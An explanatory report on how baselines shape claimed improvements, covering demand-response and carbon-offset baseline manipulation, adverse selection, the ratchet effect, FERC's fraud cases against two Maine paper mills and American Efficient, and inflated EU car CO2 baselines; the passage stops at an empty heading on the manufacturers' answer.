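# Baselines and self-made forecasts in progress claims by regulated companies and AI developers

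## Why the baseline decides the size of a claimed improvement

A baseline is the level against which someone compares a result to say how much it has improved. Every claim of progress has one, stated or not. A power company that says it has cut pollution means that it pollutes less than in some earlier year, less than it expected to, or less than its competitors. Regulators attach money and penalties to such claims. Grid operators pay factories to use less electricity than usual, and carbon registries issue credits for emissions that a project has supposedly prevented. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers now make similar claims about the abilities and safety of their models. In many of these cases, the party being judged supplies the baseline or the data behind it, and a favourable baseline makes that party look better or earns it more money.

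For anything harmful or costly, such as emissions or spending, the definition is a subtraction:

claimed improvement = baseline − outcome

A claimed cut in something harmful, such as emissions, is the baseline minus the actual figure. (For something desirable, such as factory output, the subtraction is reversed.) Suppose a cement works emits 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide this year. Its managers had forecast 120,000 tonnes, so measured against the forecast, the works has cut its emissions by 20,000 tonnes. It also emitted 100,000 tonnes last year, so measured against the past, it has made no cut. Similar works elsewhere emit 90,000 tonnes, so measured against them, it is 10,000 tonnes worse. All three statements can be true at once because they compare the same emissions with different baselines.

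What a regulator usually wants to know is how the outcome compares with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the action under judgment. Nobody can observe a counterfactual. One can only estimate it, and the baseline is the estimate. The claim therefore has two parts:

claimed improvement = (counterfactual − outcome) + (baseline − counterfactual)

The first bracket is the real improvement and the second is the error in the baseline. Suppose the cement works would have emitted 105,000 tonnes without its new kiln. The kiln then saved 5,000 tonnes, and the other 15,000 in the managers' claim come from baseline inflation, meaning that the baseline is higher than the true counterfactual. Better meters on the chimney would not correct this error, because nobody can measure what the works would have emitted without the kiln.

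### Where baselines come from

The simplest baseline is a historical one, taken from past measurements. Demand response programmes, which pay electricity customers to use less when the grid is short of power, mostly work this way. The customer receives a rate r for each unit its use falls below the baseline, which the operator computes from recent ordinary days. *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs* (Wang and Tang, 2020) lists the weekday rules of three American grid operators. PJM averages the highest four of the last five ordinary days, New York's operator averages the highest five of the last ten, and California's averages all ten. If a customer used 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13 units over five days, the PJM rule gives a baseline of 11.5, slightly above the plain average of 11, even if the customer did nothing to raise it.

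A customer who knows the rule can inflate the baseline. Wang and Tang model a customer who plans ahead without knowing when the next shortage will come, and they prove that the best plan is to overconsume on ordinary days and underconsume on shortage days. The extra use raises the average from which the operator later subtracts actual use. Their example is a stadium that turns on all its lights in the daytime. A historical baseline can also mislead without any manipulation, since the base period may include a mild winter or a strike, or may be too long ago.

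A projected baseline is a forecast of what would happen without the action. How hard it is to make depends a good deal on the subject. The Carbon Offset Guide's *What Makes a Higher-Quality Carbon Credit?* contrasts a project that captures and destroys landfill methane with a solar farm. Most of the methane would clearly have escaped, so the amount captured is close to the actual reduction. The solar farm's reduction is far less certain, because someone has to estimate how much its power displaces emissions from other plants on the grid. Forest carbon credits are similarly uncertain, because they depend on forecasts of how much forest people would have cleared.

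Forecasts also become less accurate the further ahead they extend. Millard-Ball (2012), in *The Trouble With Voluntary Emissions Trading*, asked how well a regulator could have predicted the transport emissions of developing countries in 2007. Even when this hypothetical regulator picked the best-performing of several plausible statistical models and could feed in actual economic growth as it became known, the median error was 5.5% one year ahead and 15.5% five years ahead. When he searched more than 1.3 million model specifications for the one that happened to predict best, the five-year error fell only to 12.6%. The errors arose because fast-growing economies are hard to predict, and better statistical methods would not have reduced them much.

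A third option is to compare a party with its peers. *Value of performance baseline in voluntary carbon trading under uncertainty* (Liu and Cui, 2018) discusses a "performance baseline", which spares the regulator from estimating each project's own business-as-usual emissions. The party has less influence over a baseline built from other parties' plants, though it gains a great deal if it may choose the plants. Even a fair peer comparison measures relative performance, which is slightly different from improvement, so an efficient plant can beat its peers every year without changing anything, and a high-emitting one can halve its emissions and still do worse than its peers.

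The strongest source of a baseline is a control group, especially one chosen at random. Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people, used one to test a new way of paying hospitals. According to J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, the agency that runs Medicare randomly assigned 67 metropolitan areas to the new payment and 104 to a comparison group that kept the old one. Hospitals in the first group earned a bonus if the cost of a patient's care, from the hospital stay to 90 days after discharge, came in below a target price. Spending in the comparison areas served as the estimate of what would have happened without the new payment, and hospitals in the test areas had no obvious way to raise that estimate. Control groups fail when the two groups differ by chance or when the treatment also affects the control group. More often, no control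 group is available because the claim concerns a single country or company.

The Medicare trial had two baselines. Evaluators used the comparison areas to judge whether the scheme saved money, but each hospital's bonus depended on its target price, and the target price later caused problems.

### Three ways to get a wrong baseline

A baseline can end up above the counterfactual through manipulation, honest error or adverse selection, and these can look alike from the outside. Manipulation means deliberately changing behaviour, data or assumptions to shift the baseline, as in the stadium example. Honest error happens even when everyone tries to get the number right, and it can be large. Wang and Tang cite an earlier case study of a demand response scheme in which the utility paid out at least half its revenue in rebates solely because its baseline methods were inaccurate. Even a very large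 overpayment is therefore weak evidence of cheating.

Honest errors in baselines roughly cancel out across a large scheme, as long as everyone has to take part. Some parties receive a baseline that is too high and others one that is too low, so *On the Importance of Baseline Setting in Carbon Offsets Markets* (Bento, Kanbur and Leard, 2016) distinguishes over-credited projects from under-credited ones.

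Suppose four factories will each emit 100 tonnes next year whatever the regulator does. The regulator estimates their emissions at 80, 90, 110 and 120 tonnes and uses these estimates as baselines. The estimates average 100, so they have no bias. If all four factories must join the scheme, and each pays for emissions above its baseline and earns credits for emissions below it, the claimed reductions are −20, −10, +10 and +20. They sum to zero, which is correct. If the scheme is voluntary, the first two factories look at their baselines and stay out, the other two join, and the regulator issues credits for 30 tonnes even though nobody has cut emissions or lied.

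This is adverse selection, in which parties are more likely to join a voluntary scheme if their baselines happen to favour them. A rule that rewards results below the baseline but does not penalise results above it has the same effect even if every factory joins, because the two unlucky factories would then contribute zero instead of −30.

The regulator can respond by tightening every baseline. Cutting all four by a tenth lowers them to 72, 81, 99 and 108, so only the last factory collects free credits, for 8 tonnes. But suppose the second factory could have cut 15 tonnes cheaply. It would now have to cut 19 before earning its first credit, so it makes no cut. Tightening the baselines to avoid paying for false reductions has therefore lost the scheme a real one.

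Millard-Ball's simulations suggest that this bargain is a poor one. He modelled a scheme in which developing countries could sell credits for transport emissions below a baseline, with no penalty for exceeding it, and he varied the baseline from 70% to 130% of the regulator's estimate. With a five-year forecast and a carbon price of $20 a tonne, fewer than a quarter of the credits reflected real reductions even at the best baseline, and the share fell as low as a tenth under more generous ones. A one-year forecast and a $50 price, which he regards as highly optimistic, did better but still forced a choice between genuine credits and wide participation. With the baseline at 74% of estimated emissions, every credit was genuine but only Azerbaijan and Lebanon took part. Raising it to 116% brought in nearly every country, but only 28% of the credits were genuine. The direction of the result does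 not depend on anyone being dishonest, but the scheme never existed, and the main runs assume that each country knows its own future emissions perfectly, which overstates its advantage over the regulator.

Real programmes show the same pattern. The US Acid Rain Program, a market in permits for sulphur dioxide from power plants, let generating units outside the mandatory scheme join voluntarily. Juan-Pablo Montero studied these volunteers in the late 1990s in *Voluntary Compliance with Market-Based Environmental Policy*. According to Millard-Ball's summary of his results, units were more likely to join if their baselines were higher than what they would have emitted without joining. Sulphur dioxide emissions rose, and society was worse off overall, even after counting the savings from cheaper abatement.

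Medicare provides a cleaner test, because the same scheme was compulsory for two years and then became voluntary for half the hospitals in the test areas. Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues found in *Voluntary Regulation* (2021) that hospitals were more likely to stay in the scheme if they could raise their revenue without changing their behaviour. These hospitals resemble the third and fourth factories, with target prices in place of emissions baselines. The researchers estimated that the voluntary version made inefficient transfers to hospitals and left society worse off than the ordinary payment system would have.

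Self-selection can also keep the participants a regulator wants. Einav and colleagues found that hospitals that had changed their behaviour a lot when participation was compulsory were more likely to stay. *Inducing Participation and Performance Using Financial Incentives* found that, in another voluntary Medicare reform, hospitals that joined because of the predicted financial gain went on to save more than the average participant. A high rate of joining among parties with favourable baselines is therefore a reason to examine the claimed savings closely, but it does not by itself show that they are false.

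### How far it pays to inflate

Manipulation responds to prices, and a very small model shows how. Let a party earn r for each unit of claimed reduction. It can raise its baseline by m units, at a cost of k·m²/2. The square means that each further unit costs more than the one before: the first few tonnes may need only a generous assumption in a spreadsheet, while later ones require running machines for no purpose or explaining strange data. The party's gain from inflation is

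r·m − k·m²/2

and it is largest where one more unit of inflation costs exactly what it earns, k·m = r. The party therefore chooses m = r/k.

If the reward, r, is $20 a tonne and k is 0.5, the tenth tonne of inflation costs about $5 and the fortieth about $20, so the party stops at 40 tonnes. It collects $800 for those tonnes, spends $400 obtaining them and keeps $400. If it also made a real cut of 10 tonnes, it will claim 50. In the formula, inflation doesn't depend on the size of the real cut, so a firm that made large cuts inflates its claim by as much as a firm that made none. Doubling the reward doubles the inflation, which is a problem for a regulator who raises the price to get more real reductions.

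How far a customer inflates its baseline depends on whether each extra unit of inflation costs more than the last. *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs* (2017) analyzes a case in which every unit costs the same. California's grid operator adjusts a customer's baseline according to the customer's power use in the hours just before a shortage, and it caps the adjustment at 20%. A customer who uses extra power in those hours pays the retail price and gains the reward for each extra unit. If the reward is higher than the retail price, each extra unit is equally profitable, so every customer inflates its baseline up to the 20% cap, which is the only limit in this case.

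Now add enforcement. Suppose an auditor detects inflation with probability p and charges a penalty f for each inflated unit. The expected penalty is p·f a unit, and the party chooses

m = (r − p·f)/k

or zero if the expected penalty is at least r. With a one-in-four chance of detection and a penalty of $40 a tonne, the expected penalty is $10 and inflation falls from 40 tonnes to 20. Stopping it altogether takes a penalty of $80, four times the reward. With a one-in-ten chance it takes $200. A flat fine works differently, since it does not grow with the offence. The party compares the expected fine with its whole profit of $400. At one-in-four odds, any fine below $1,600 leaves it inflating by the full 40 tonnes. Similar levers appear in *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism* (2019), a design in which customers state their own baselines.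 There the penalty, together with the probability that the operator will call on a given customer, controls the amount of inflation.

In practice, the weak point is probably p. If a plant's true counterfactual is 1,000 tonnes, inflating the baseline by 40 tonnes makes it 4% too high. The median five-year forecast error that Millard-Ball found was almost four times that. An auditor who finds a baseline 4% too high cannot tell from that alone whether the error was manipulation or an honest mistake, and will struggle to justify a penalty. Large honest errors therefore do direct harm and also make manipulation harder to detect.

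### The ratchet effect

The model so far covers a single period. When a party expects this year's results to shape next year's baseline, it has a further reason to underperform. The classic case is Soviet planning, where ministries gave each enterprise an output target and paid its managers a bonus for meeting it. The economist Martin Weitzman described two problems with this arrangement in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976). Before the planners set the target, the manager wanted them to believe that the enterprise could produce little, because a low target made the bonus easier to earn. This is baseline inflation with the sign reversed, because the planners wanted more output. After the target was set, the manager still had reason not to exceed it by much, because the planners would base next year's target on this year's output.

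The second incentive, to hold back today because good results raise tomorrow's target, is called the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1979), in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives*, a working paper published in a journal the following year, modelled it over many periods with an explicit rule for how planners revise the target. A simplified version shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a manager earns a bonus of $10 for each unit above target, and planners move the target halfway towards actual output each year. One extra unit today earns $10, but it raises next year's target by half a unit, which costs the manager $5, then the following year's by a quarter, which costs $2.50, and so on. If the manager discounts future money at 10% a year, those losses are worth about $8.33 today. The extra unit therefore brings a net gain of about $1.67, so the manager has no financial reason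 to produce it if the effort costs more than that.

Suppose a manager earns a bonus b for each extra unit of output, and planners close a fraction λ of the gap between the target and actual output each year. At a discount rate d, an extra unit is worth b·d/(d + λ) to the manager. This value falls as λ rises, so planners who adjust the target faster get less output. Emissions baselines that a regulator updates from recent data have the same effect. A tonne saved this year lowers next year's baseline, so a firm that could cut deeply may prefer to cut slowly and say that more is impossible.

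From 1971, Soviet planners tried to solve the first problem by letting each enterprise choose its own target and paying a larger bonus for a more ambitious one. British regulators later offered utilities similar menus of contracts. Weitzman thought the Soviet reform was clever but noted that it only weakened the ratchet, because planners meant to set targets for five years at a time, and did not remove it.

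The importance of the ratchet effect outside planned economies is less settled. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects in laboratory experiments, but they almost vanished once firms or workers had to compete. *The Ratchet Effect*, which draws on nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, found that targets rose after good performance. But good performance was also associated with managers finding the next target easier, so they had little reason to hold back, and the study rejects the ratchet hypothesis. This pattern was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible. The incentive to hold back thus seems to require a superior who cannot credibly promise restraint in raising targets and a party that faces little competition, conditions that fit a regulated monopoly better than a sales manager.

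### What to ask of a baseline

How far to trust a baseline depends mostly on four things, the first of which is who sets it. In carbon markets, the party with the most to gain often sets the baseline, because the regulator knows less about the project than its owner does. Liu and Cui (2017) modelled such baselines in *Baseline manipulation in voluntary carbon offset programs* and concluded that developers with higher emissions are more likely to manipulate them. When they applied the model to American commercial buildings, baselines often came out too high even with third-party verification.

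The date when the baseline is fixed also matters. If the base period ended before anyone knew it would count, no one can have changed their behaviour to influence it. But an old baseline becomes a worse estimate of the counterfactual as the world changes, and if a regulator keeps updating it to prevent this, the ratchet effect returns.

An inspector can check a measurement by reading a meter, but testing a forecast requires the assumptions and data behind it, and ideally a second estimate from someone with no stake in the result. If the baseline depends on a company's private plans, outsiders may have only the company's word for what it would otherwise have done.

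The last thing to establish is what happens if the baseline turns out to be wrong. Someone may recover the payment, impose a penalty large enough to offset the chance of escaping detection, or only correct the baseline for the next round. If nothing happens, p·f is zero and the party is back at r/k.

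## Paper mills that raised their electricity baseline in New England

In July 2007 two paper mills in Maine turned down their own generators for five working days, bought more power from the grid, and then turned the generators back up. New England's grid operator used those five days to set the mills' baselines. For the next six months it paid the mills for cutting their electricity use, although neither had changed how it operated. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates American wholesale electricity markets, later found that this was fraud. One of the mills and the other's consultant fought the finding in court, and the last of the cases ended in a settlement in 2020.

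### How the programme set a baseline

In demand response, a grid operator pays a customer such as a factory to draw less from the grid when power is scarce, which can be cheaper than paying another power station to start up. ISO New England, which runs the grid in the six New England states, began its Day-Ahead Load Response Program in June 2005. The details below come mostly from FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against Competitive Energy Services (CES), a consultancy in Portland, Maine, that advised one of the mills.

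ISO New England set a new customer's initial baseline by averaging the customer's use of grid power for each hour of the day over the first five business days after it joined. The meter recorded only power taken from the grid, so a factory with its own generator could raise its reading without using more power, by generating less.

After that, the customer could offer each day to reduce its load between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. on the next working day. It named a price from $50 to $1,000 per megawatt-hour (MWh), the energy of one megawatt (MW) flowing for an hour. If the market price was high enough, ISO New England accepted the offer and paid the market price for the reduction, calculated by subtracting the metered load from the baseline. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) gives the example of a customer with a baseline of 19 MW that draws 16 MW and is paid for a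 reduction of 3 MW.

ISO New England also updated the baseline to follow changes in the customer's business. On each ordinary day, it replaced the baseline with a weighted average of the previous baseline and that day's reading. It excluded weekends, holidays and any day on which it had accepted an offer from the customer. The customer should be using less than usual on days with accepted offers, so counting them would lower its baseline each time it did what the operator wanted, which is the ratchet effect again. But the baseline stays current only if the customer also has plenty of days without an accepted offer. A customer whose offers were accepted every day could keep its first baseline indefinitely, and in late 2007 the daytime market price in New England was nearly always above $50.

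### Rumford's five days

The Rumford Paper Company's mill used about 95 MW at full operation. It relied mainly on its own 110 MW generator because, at 2007 fuel prices, generating power was cheaper than buying it. In spring 2007, Richard Silkman, the managing member of CES, suggested to Rumford's parent company that the mill join the programme. According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against Silkman, he proposed that the mill run its generator at a lower level during the five baseline days. He and Rumford expected the extra grid power to cost about $120,000, and he told the mill's managers that they could earn this back within a week.

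The baseline days were 24 to 27 July and 30 July. On each day, the mill's draw from the grid rose to 30 to 45 MW shortly before 7 a.m. and fell back to 5 to 10 MW at 6 p.m. FERC found that the mill had generated 30 to 40 MW less than it otherwise would have. The generator ran normally again from 31 July. Rumford or CES offered a reduction on almost every working day until early February 2008, nearly always at the $50 minimum. ISO New England accepted nearly all of these offers, so the baseline hardly changed.

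ISO New England paid $36,193 for the first day and $3,336,965 over the whole period, and it spread the cost across the region's electricity customers. The mill received 85% of the money, CES received 5%, and the remaining 10% went to Constellation NewEnergy, the power supplier that had enrolled the mill. CES acknowledged that it had not expected Rumford to use less energy as part of the programme. According to FERC's enforcement staff, Silkman acknowledged in testimony that Rumford's managers had told him the mill would apparently be paid for doing nothing.

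A simplified version, with round numbers close to Rumford's, shows where the money came from. Suppose a mill uses 95 MW and normally generates 87 MW, so it draws 8 MW from the grid. On the five baseline days it generates only 57 MW and draws 38 MW. On its first day in the programme it generates 87 MW again, draws 8 MW, and offers a 30 MW reduction at $50. The market price is $70, so the operator accepts and pays

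(38 − 8) MW × 11 hours × $70 = $23,100

The mill used 95 MW throughout and would have drawn the same 8 MW from the grid that day without the programme, so the real reduction is zero and the whole 30 MW is baseline error. To raise the baseline, the mill bought an extra 30 MW for 55 hours, or 1,650 MWh, which cost $115,500 at $70 per MWh, before subtracting the fuel it saved. With 85% of the payments, it recovers that cost in six working days.

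If the operator had rejected the mill's offers, the baseline would have fallen back toward the mill's actual purchases. Suppose each new reading has a weight of one tenth. One day at 8 MW lowers the baseline from 38 to 35 MW, and after n such days the remaining error is 30 × 0.9ⁿ MW, which is about 10 MW after two working weeks and less than 4 MW after four. The daily $50 offers therefore mattered as much as the extra purchases in July, because they let the mill pay to inflate the baseline once and then collect on it every working day for six months.

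### Lincoln's three megawatts

Lincoln Paper and Tissue, a mill with about 400 employees, did much the same on a smaller scale. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against Lincoln records that the mill turned down an old 4 MW generator by about 3 MW during the programme hours of its five baseline days. This raised the mill's draw from the grid from roughly 16 to 19 MW. The replacement power cost about $10,000, and Lincoln then collected $379,016, its share of the $445,901 that ISO New England paid out.

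Lincoln confirmed with Constellation in July and August 2007 that successful offers would freeze its baseline. But its offers failed on seven days, five times because it missed the deadline. By February its baseline had fallen from 19.39 to 17.73 MW. If the true level was still 16 MW, the failed offers had removed about half of the inflation in the baseline.

### The defence and FERC's reply

The facts were mostly undisputed. Lincoln conceded that it had set its baseline by turning down the generator, and CES did not deny giving Rumford the advice, but both denied that their actions were fraud.

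Their strongest argument was that no rule prohibited turning down the generators during the baseline days. The programme manual allowed owners of on-site generators to take part but gave no instructions on how to run a generator on those days, and CES argued that the programme documents did not discuss the matter. It also argued that Rumford's purchases from the grid and sales to it varied too much to define a normal baseline for the mill. FERC replied that conduct can be fraudulent without breaking a specific rule, and that the programme only required a customer to run its plant as it routinely would. Both mills had turned down their generators during the programme hours of the five baseline days and at no other time, even though grid power cost them more than generating. FERC could find no reason for this except to raise the baseline. The timing seems a good answer to the argument about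 normal operation, since those five days were clearly unusual even without a precise figure for Rumford's usual load.

Lincoln argued that its generator was already a form of demand response, because running it reduced the mill's draw from the grid. It said that turning the generator down during the baseline days therefore showed the grid operator how much the mill would draw without it, and that the programme should pay for the difference. Grid operators disagree about whether to pay for on-site generation. By 2013, FERC had accepted New York rules that barred payment for reductions made with a customer's own generator, and New England rules that allowed it when the customer drew less from the grid as a result.

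But Lincoln's argument relies on the wrong counterfactual. The mill ran the generator because it saved money, and a Lincoln witness testified that the mill would probably not have turned the generator down if it had stayed out of the programme. The mill drew about 16 MW with the programme, the same as it would have drawn without it. FERC similarly answered that even where the rules allow payment for on-site generation, a customer that would run its generator anyway may not switch it off to set the baseline.

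Lincoln also said that the generator was unreliable, so a baseline with little generation in it was a reasonable forecast of the mill's future needs. If the generator had been failing often, the baseline would have been an honest error, or no error at all. FERC's staff pointed to the outage record, which showed that, apart from mill downtime and a scheduled overhaul, the generator had failed five times in the 16 months up to July 2007 and was out of service three times from then until December.

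CES compared Rumford to a nuclear plant, which receives capacity payments even though it would run without them. FERC answered that capacity payments reward a commitment to be available, whereas this programme paid for actual reductions in energy use. A market may reasonably pay for a guarantee of something that would have happened anyway.

The respondents also noted that Constellation and ISO New England had the meter data and did not object. In November 2007, after Rumford's generator failed, ISO New England told CES to restore the July baseline. FERC replied that ISO New England did not know how the mill had produced that baseline. CES claimed that Silkman had explained his advice to Constellation at least three times, but FERC's staff found no credible evidence of this. In January 2008 Constellation wrote to its customers about inflated baselines, and ISO New England circulated a presentation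 describing the practice. CES kept submitting offers. It said the letter had gone to every customer and did not concern Rumford in particular. FERC took CES's inaction as further evidence of bad faith.

The lack of an explicit rule is a serious objection to a multimillion-dollar penalty, and a court might have given it more weight than FERC did. But it is irrelevant to whether the mills reduced their load.

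### What the respondents paid

FERC began investigating in early 2008, after a referral from ISO New England's market monitors. Rumford settled first, in March 2013. According to Troutman Energy Report's *Rumford Paper Company Settles Market Manipulation Investigation* (2013), Rumford agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and return its profits, but FERC accepted about $3 million in total because the company was bankrupt. The Portland Press Herald reported that Rumford neither admitted nor denied liability. In August 2013, FERC ordered Lincoln, CES and Silkman to pay as well.

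| Party | Received from the programme | Penalty and repayment set by FERC | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumford | $2,836,419 | $10,000,000 + $2,836,419 (agreed) | $3,036,419 in total (2013) |
| Lincoln | $379,016 | $5,000,000 + $379,016 | The same sums, as claims in its bankruptcy (2016) |
| CES | $166,841 | $7,500,000 + $166,841 | $708,159 + $166,841 (2020) |
| Silkman | Through CES | $1,250,000 | $600,000 (2020) |

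FERC's staff had proposed a penalty of $4.4 million for Lincoln, and FERC raised it to $5 million. FERC adopted the amounts the staff had proposed for CES and Silkman.

None of the three paid, so in December 2013 FERC asked a federal court in Massachusetts to enforce its orders. In April 2016 the court refused to dismiss the cases and moved them to Maine. By then Lincoln was in bankruptcy and selling its assets. It settled that June, admitting the facts but neither admitting nor denying fraud, and FERC acknowledged it did not know how much of the money it would receive.

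CES and Silkman continued to contest the case after Rumford settled. CES told the Maine reporter Tux Turkel that FERC's case would fail in a fair court hearing. CES and Silkman later argued that FERC had acted too late, but the court in Maine rejected this argument in January 2019, according to Troutman Energy Report's *District Court Rules FERC Enforcement Claim Not Barred Statute Limitations* (2019). They settled in November 2020 for amounts that total $1,475,000, as listed in FERC's *Orders Show Cause Proceedings*. Portland Press Herald's *Long-running dispute over regional energy market settled* (2020) says they will pay over seven years, which means until about 2027, twenty years after the baseline days. Because the cases settled, no court decided whether the conduct was fraud.

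The settlements were uneven as deterrents. Rumford paid back what it had received plus $200,000, and it had also spent $120,000 on grid power. Even with that expense, a mill facing the same settlement would expect to profit unless it thought its chance of getting caught was about nine in ten or higher. The advisers did much worse, since CES and Silkman together agreed to pay nearly nine times what CES had earned. Both amounts reflect bankruptcy or bargaining, so they are weak evidence of what FERC thought would deter the next mill.

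### Changing the rules

ISO New England acted much faster than the courts. In February 2008 it obtained a minimum offer price tied to the cost of fuel, which raised the minimum from $50 on 8 February to $121 on 11 February. In the example above, with a market price of $70, the mill's offers would no longer be accepted. The mill would earn nothing on those days, and each day's reading would bring the baseline closer to 8 MW.

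This change did not alter the baseline formula, so a new customer could still inflate its baseline by turning down its generator for five days, although the inflation would usually fade within weeks. ISO New England told FERC that finding a better formula was complex and could take from several months to more than a year. The programme expired in May 2012, and FERC has since approved new rules for demand response in the region. The New York, California and PJM rules that Wang and Tang describe do not set the baseline from a single week that a customer could prepare for, but the stadium's trick would still work under them.

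### Later cases about claimed savings

FERC's later cases on demand reductions have concerned parts of the claim other than the baseline. In California, it settled with two companies, Leapfrog and OhmConnect, that sold reductions on behalf of groups of customers. Mondaq's *FERC Approves Enforcements Settlements With Two Demand Response Providers* explains that the market's rules required companies to offer only reductions they could reasonably expect to deliver. OhmConnect told utilities about ninety days ahead how much it would provide, and FERC (2023) noted that it then offered those same amounts in the market each day. The doubtful number was the company's forecast of its own performance, which an accurate baseline would not have corrected. Both companies agreed to the facts without admitting or denying a violation.

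The much larger case against American Efficient is closer to the subject, though it does not involve an inflated customer baseline. The company took part in capacity markets, which pay suppliers to commit to providing power or lowering demand in a future year. Mondaq's *FERC Proposes Landmark Penalty For Alleged Energy Efficiency Resource Capacity Market Manipulation* describes the staff's allegations that American Efficient paid manufacturers, distributors and retailers for data on their sales of energy-efficient products, estimated how much the products would reduce peak demand, and sold the estimated reduction as capacity. The staff also alleged that the company had no contracts with the people who bought the products and gave them no discounts.

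If a customer would have bought an efficient light bulb anyway, American Efficient did not cause the electricity savings from that bulb. Rumford distorted the measurements behind its baseline, whereas American Efficient, according to FERC, claimed credit for savings it had not caused. National Law Review's *FERC Imposes $1.1 Billion Penalty for Alleged ‘Brazen’ Capacity Market Fraud* (2026) lists three separate grounds for FERC's decision: the programme was not designed to reduce energy use, American Efficient manipulated the market, and it did not own or control the reductions it sold. The third ground would apply even if the savings were real.

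On 15 April 2026 FERC ordered American Efficient and its affiliates to return about $410 million, plus interest, and to pay a $722 million penalty. As with Rumford and Lincoln, FERC may not collect the full amount. By August 2026 the company was in bankruptcy. *Grid Operator Objects To American Efficient's Ch. 11 Loan* (Zigterman, 2026) reported that PJM, the grid operator due to receive nearly all of the returned money, was opposing the company's request for an $11.5 million loan. PJM said that American Efficient was no longer operating and that current rules made its business impossible.

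## Carmakers and the starting year for European CO2 targets

In November 2017 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed that new cars emit 15% less carbon dioxide (CO2) per kilometre by 2025 and 30% less by 2030, both relative to 2021. The 2021 level would depend on the emissions carmakers declared for the cars they sold in 2020. Like the paper mills in Maine, carmakers knew in advance which measurements would set their baseline, and they had about two years to prepare. In July 2018 the Commission's scientists warned that some official figures were already too high.

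### Two laboratory tests

A car's official CO2 figure comes from a laboratory test in which the car follows a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers. Until 2017 the EU used the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a test from the 1970s with loose rules. The gap between NEDC figures and emissions on the road had reached almost 40% by 2017, according to *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles* (2023), by Suarez, Komnos and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. In September 2017 the EU began to replace the NEDC with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which uses a longer, more demanding cycle and more realistic vehicle weights. The same car usually gets a higher figure on the new test.

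The EU had already set a limit of 95 grams per kilometre (g/km) for the average new car from 2020, as measured by the NEDC. A sudden change of test would have made that limit much stricter, so regulators kept the NEDC for checking compliance in 2020 and switched to the WLTP in 2021. During the changeover, every new car had a CO2 figure from each test. Nobody could yet say exactly what WLTP figure was equivalent to 95 g/km under the NEDC, so the Commission asked for a percentage cut from the 2021 level and left the limit in grams for later.

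To translate the old limit, regulators used each carmaker's own figures from 2020. Leaving out an adjustment for vehicle weight, the rule was

WLTP target for 2021 = 95 × (average WLTP figure in 2020 ÷ average NEDC figure in 2020)

Suppose a carmaker's models average 100 g/km on the NEDC and 120 on the WLTP. Its target is 95 × 120/100, or 114 g/km. If it raises its WLTP average to 126 without changing its cars, the target becomes 119.7. If it also lowers its NEDC average to 96, the target becomes 124.7.

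A low NEDC figure also helped the carmaker meet the 2020 limit. A high WLTP figure had no effect on compliance in 2020, and from 2021 the carmaker could go back to declaring lower ones. Because the 2025 and 2030 targets were percentages of the 2021 level, one year of high figures would loosen the rules for more than a decade. The Oeko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, examined this conversion in an October 2017 paper and later wrote in *CO2 emission standards for cars and vans* that the Commission had "unintentionally created a huge incentive" for high WLTP values.

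### What the JRC found in 2018

In an approval test, an authority supervises the measurement of a car's emissions, and the manufacturer then declares a figure for the car's certificate. The WLTP rules forbid a declared figure below the measured one but set no upper limit. Legislators had been guarding against figures that were too low since Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had used software to hide diesel exhaust.

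The JRC compared declared and measured WLTP figures in 114 data sets. The declared figures were 4.5% higher on average and as much as 13% higher, according to de Carbonnel's Reuters report, *EU warns carmakers manipulating new emissions tests*. BVRLA's *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels* notes that under the NEDC, declared figures had typically been about 4% below measured ones.

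The Commission also suspected that some of the measured figures were too high. It described cars that started the WLTP test with a depleted battery, so the engine burned extra fuel to recharge it. It also said testers had disabled the start-stop function, which switches the engine off when the car stops, and had driven in gears that raised emissions. The evidence for this was much weaker. The battery data came from two cars, and Müller (2018), in *EU carmakers 'inflating' emissions to skew carbon targets*, quotes officials as saying they had only "some evidence" that manufacturers set up cars differently for the two tests.

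The commissioners for climate and industry described these findings in a letter to the legislators negotiating the new targets on 18 July 2018. *European Commission finds evidence of car industry manipulating WLTP tests* reports that the campaign group Transport & Environment obtained the letter and published it with the Commission's explanatory paper. The Commission's paper named no carmaker, and its title referred to a "risk" of an inflated starting point. The baseline year, 2020, was 17 months away, but a car approved in 2018 could keep its figures and still be on sale then.

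### How much of the cut would disappear

If the required cut is c and the baseline is too high by a fraction i, the real cut is

1 − (1 − c) × (1 + i)

If the baseline is inflated by 4.5%, a promised 15% cut is really a cut of 1 − 0.85 × 1.045, or about 11.2%, which is about a quarter less than promised. If every carmaker had inflated its figures by 13%, the highest difference the JRC found, the real cut would have been 4%, and at 17.6% there would have been no cut at all. The proportional loss is smaller for larger cuts. The same 4.5% reduces the proposed 30% cut for 2030 to 26.9%, a loss of about a tenth.

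Inflated measurements would raise the baseline further. Transport & Environment's *Documents reveal* gives the example of a car that emits 100 g/km in a properly run test and 105 g/km in a manipulated one. If its manufacturer then declares 4.5% more than the measured value, the baseline is 109.7 g/km. A 15% cut from that baseline gives 93.3 g/km, a real reduction of 6.7% from the original 100 g/km.

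All these figures assume that carmakers stop inflating their declared CO2 values after the baseline year. If they declared values 4.5% too high in both 2020 and 2025, the baseline and the result would be inflated by the same proportion, and the real cut would still be 15%. A safety margin therefore weakens a percentage target only if it is temporary.

### The manufacturers' answer

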